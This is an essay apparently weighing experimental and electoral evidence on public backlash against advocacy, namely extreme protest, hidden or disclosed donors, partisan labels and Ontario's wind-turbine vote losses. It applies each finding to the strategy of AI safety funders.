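Experiments have found that advocates lose public support when their behaviour provokes people. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them with plans registered in advance. According to the psychology website Psyciencia, 3,399 people took part. Participants read about movements that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property, and expressed less support for those that used extreme tactics. This held for movements on the left and the right, including animal-rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion groups.

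An outline of the research on Stanford University's website, also titled *The Activist's Dilemma*, describes how the effect seems to work. Observers judged extreme protests immoral and so felt less emotional connection to the movement, which led them to identify with it less and support it less. The dilemma is that the same protests can draw attention to a cause and pressure institutions.

James Ozden points out in his critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, that every participant in the experiments heard about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, extreme protests get far more coverage. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a quiet march and it wins over 3% of them, while 100,000 hear about a blocked highway and it wins over 1%. The blockade gains 1,000 supporters and the march only 300, even though the march persuades a larger share of the people who hear about it.

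This works only if the extreme protest still wins some people over. If the blockade puts off 1% of those who hear about it, the extra coverage means it loses 1,000 supporters. So the important question is whether extreme protest lowers support compared with no protest, rather than with a moderate protest. The answer probably varies by cause, because a movement that few people have heard of has more to gain from attention than one whose demands are already familiar.

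The finding applies fairly directly to a foundation that funds disruptive protest. It is much weaker evidence about research grants, fellowships and lobbying, which hardly anyone would call extreme. Election spending is somewhere in between. Many people in Oregon thought it was wrong for a billionaire to try to buy a House seat, and if moral disapproval drives people away, a large enough advertising campaign might have an effect similar to that of blocking a road. This is a guess, because the experiments varied what protesters did, not spending.

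### Naming the donors

In a more directly relevant experiment, Dowling and Wichowsky showed people an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. Participants who saw information about the donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. The researchers suggest that voters may discount a group's advertisement when they know more about who is behind it.

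Unfamiliar groups benefit because their names give viewers nothing to object to. *Reading the Fine Print*, a study of disclosure in issue advertising, notes that such groups often choose names that suggest ordinary citizens organised them, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". It also notes that earlier experiments with candidate advertisements found unknown groups persuasive. "Protect Our Future", "Leading the Future" and "Public First" are similar names.

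Three British experiments, reported in *Online political adverts* (2024), had similar results. UK voters judged real Facebook advertisements labelled as coming from partisan or apparently non-partisan sources. Partisan material that clashed with a voter's own views could get a better reception if it seemed to come from a non-partisan group than from a party.

These results support the claim that visible funding has drawbacks, and they seem to be a reason to hide it. But participants see an advertisement for only a few minutes, so the experiments don't measure the effect of a reporter writing about the donor a year later, as one from Politico did with the Horizon fellowships.

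Suppose that hiding the donor makes a campaign 20% more effective than naming the donor openly would. Suppose also that if the donor is exposed, the campaign is only half as effective as an openly funded one. Hiding the donor is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 29%. These numbers are invented, but a donor giving millions of dollars to shape AI policy should probably expect a higher chance than that. Exposure can also damage other groups that take money from the same donor, which this calculation leaves out. A small donor to an obscure campaign has less to fear and might do better by staying anonymous.

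The experiments also don't show what viewers object to. Viewers may dislike large donors, or they may discount any message they know comes from an interested party. If they discount all such messages, disclosure would hurt the AI industry's advertising at least as much as the safety donors', and disclosure laws could help the safety side overall. Industry groups such as Build American AI also benefit from anonymity.

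None of this applies easily to lobbying. A voter briefly sees an advertisement from an unfamiliar group, while a senator's staff deal with the same groups for years and can look up their funders. Staff may also care less than voters about who those funders are, as the Republican offices that kept hosting Horizon fellows apparently did.

### Partisan labels and AI

Critics of AI safety groups have tried to give them a political label, such as "woke left", as well as tying them to a donor. An experiment on chatbots, rather than advocacy groups, suggests that such labels can weaken a message. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are politically biased. The study, which had 2,144 participants, compared a suggestion of heavy partisan bias with one of light bias and measured how much people still agreed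 with a misconception afterwards.

The parallel with advocacy is loose. Someone correcting a misconception can appeal to settled facts, while a safety group is asking people to believe a forecast, and people may hold a chatbot and a nonprofit to different standards. Still, if suspicion of bias makes even a factual correction less convincing, it probably makes a warning about extinction less convincing too.

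A more direct experiment would show Democrats and Republicans the same warning about AI but vary the organisation and funder named beneath it. One version should also include an attack on the funder. Researchers should report each party's results separately, since an average could hide a widening gap between the parties. Repeating the survey a month later would test whether any effect lasted.

### Wind turbines and votes in Ontario

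The clearest measurement of a backlash concerns the cost of a policy. In 2009 Ontario's Liberal government passed the Green Energy Act, which offered companies long contracts for renewable power and stopped local governments from blocking wind farms. In a poll the next year, 90% of respondents supported wind energy in their region, but more than 50 groups organised against the turbines. In the 2011 election the Liberals lost their majority by one seat.

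*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) estimates how many votes the Liberals lost because of wind turbines. The study covers the 26 districts where companies had proposed or built wind farms, which contain 6,186 precincts averaging 350 voters each. By 2011, 184 of these precincts had a proposed or working turbine, including 52 with a working one. Stokes compared how the Liberal vote changed across the 2003, 2007 and 2011 elections in precincts with and without turbines.

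That comparison would mislead if developers had chosen places that were already turning against the Liberals. Stokes thinks this is unlikely, since communities couldn't refuse a project and companies earned the most where the wind was strongest. As a check, a second method used wind strength, which doesn't depend on local politics, to predict where companies would propose turbines. Both methods showed that the Liberals lost support, with estimates ranging from 4 to 10 percentage points. The effect reached precincts three kilometres away.

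The total came to about 6,050 votes, mostly from previous voters who switched parties. That is under 0.3% of the roughly 2.2 million voters in the 26 districts, so it could have changed the result only in very close races. The same precincts hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no power over the turbines. Voters seem to have known who was responsible rather than turning against all Liberals.

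The political consequences were out of proportion to the number of votes. Newspapers blamed the lost majority on rural anger about wind farms, and the government responded with what amounted to a moratorium on new ones. A policy that nine in ten people had supported stalled because a small, angry minority lived in the right places and could plausibly claim to have decided an election, and politicians had to act on that claim long before anyone could check it.

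This study is useful for judging donors because every precinct had the same provincial government, law and environmental movement, and they differed mainly in whether there was a turbine nearby. The cross-national study of climate opposition could not separate the effects of laws from those of advocacy in this way. In Ontario, a policy's local burden was enough to provoke a backlash, and a quieter movement would have done little to prevent it if the turbines had gone up in the same places.

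Some of the estimated lost votes reflect campaigning against the turbines, since by 2011 every district with a turbine had at least one opposition group. People may also have resented having no say in the decision as much as they disliked the noise or the view. If so, Ontario could have reduced the backlash by leaving local governments some control, though its premier thought local vetoes would have kept the industry out of the province altogether.

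How much of this applies to other catastrophic risks depends on whom the policy burdens. Carbon taxes and power lines burden identifiable voters. So do data centres, which explains why the 2026 ballot measures went so badly for the AI industry. A rule requiring safety tests for the most advanced AI models mainly burdens a few companies. These companies have few votes, so they are more likely to oppose the rule through lobbying and campaign money. Donors therefore have little reason to expect a popular revolt against safety tests, or to be reassured by the lack of one.
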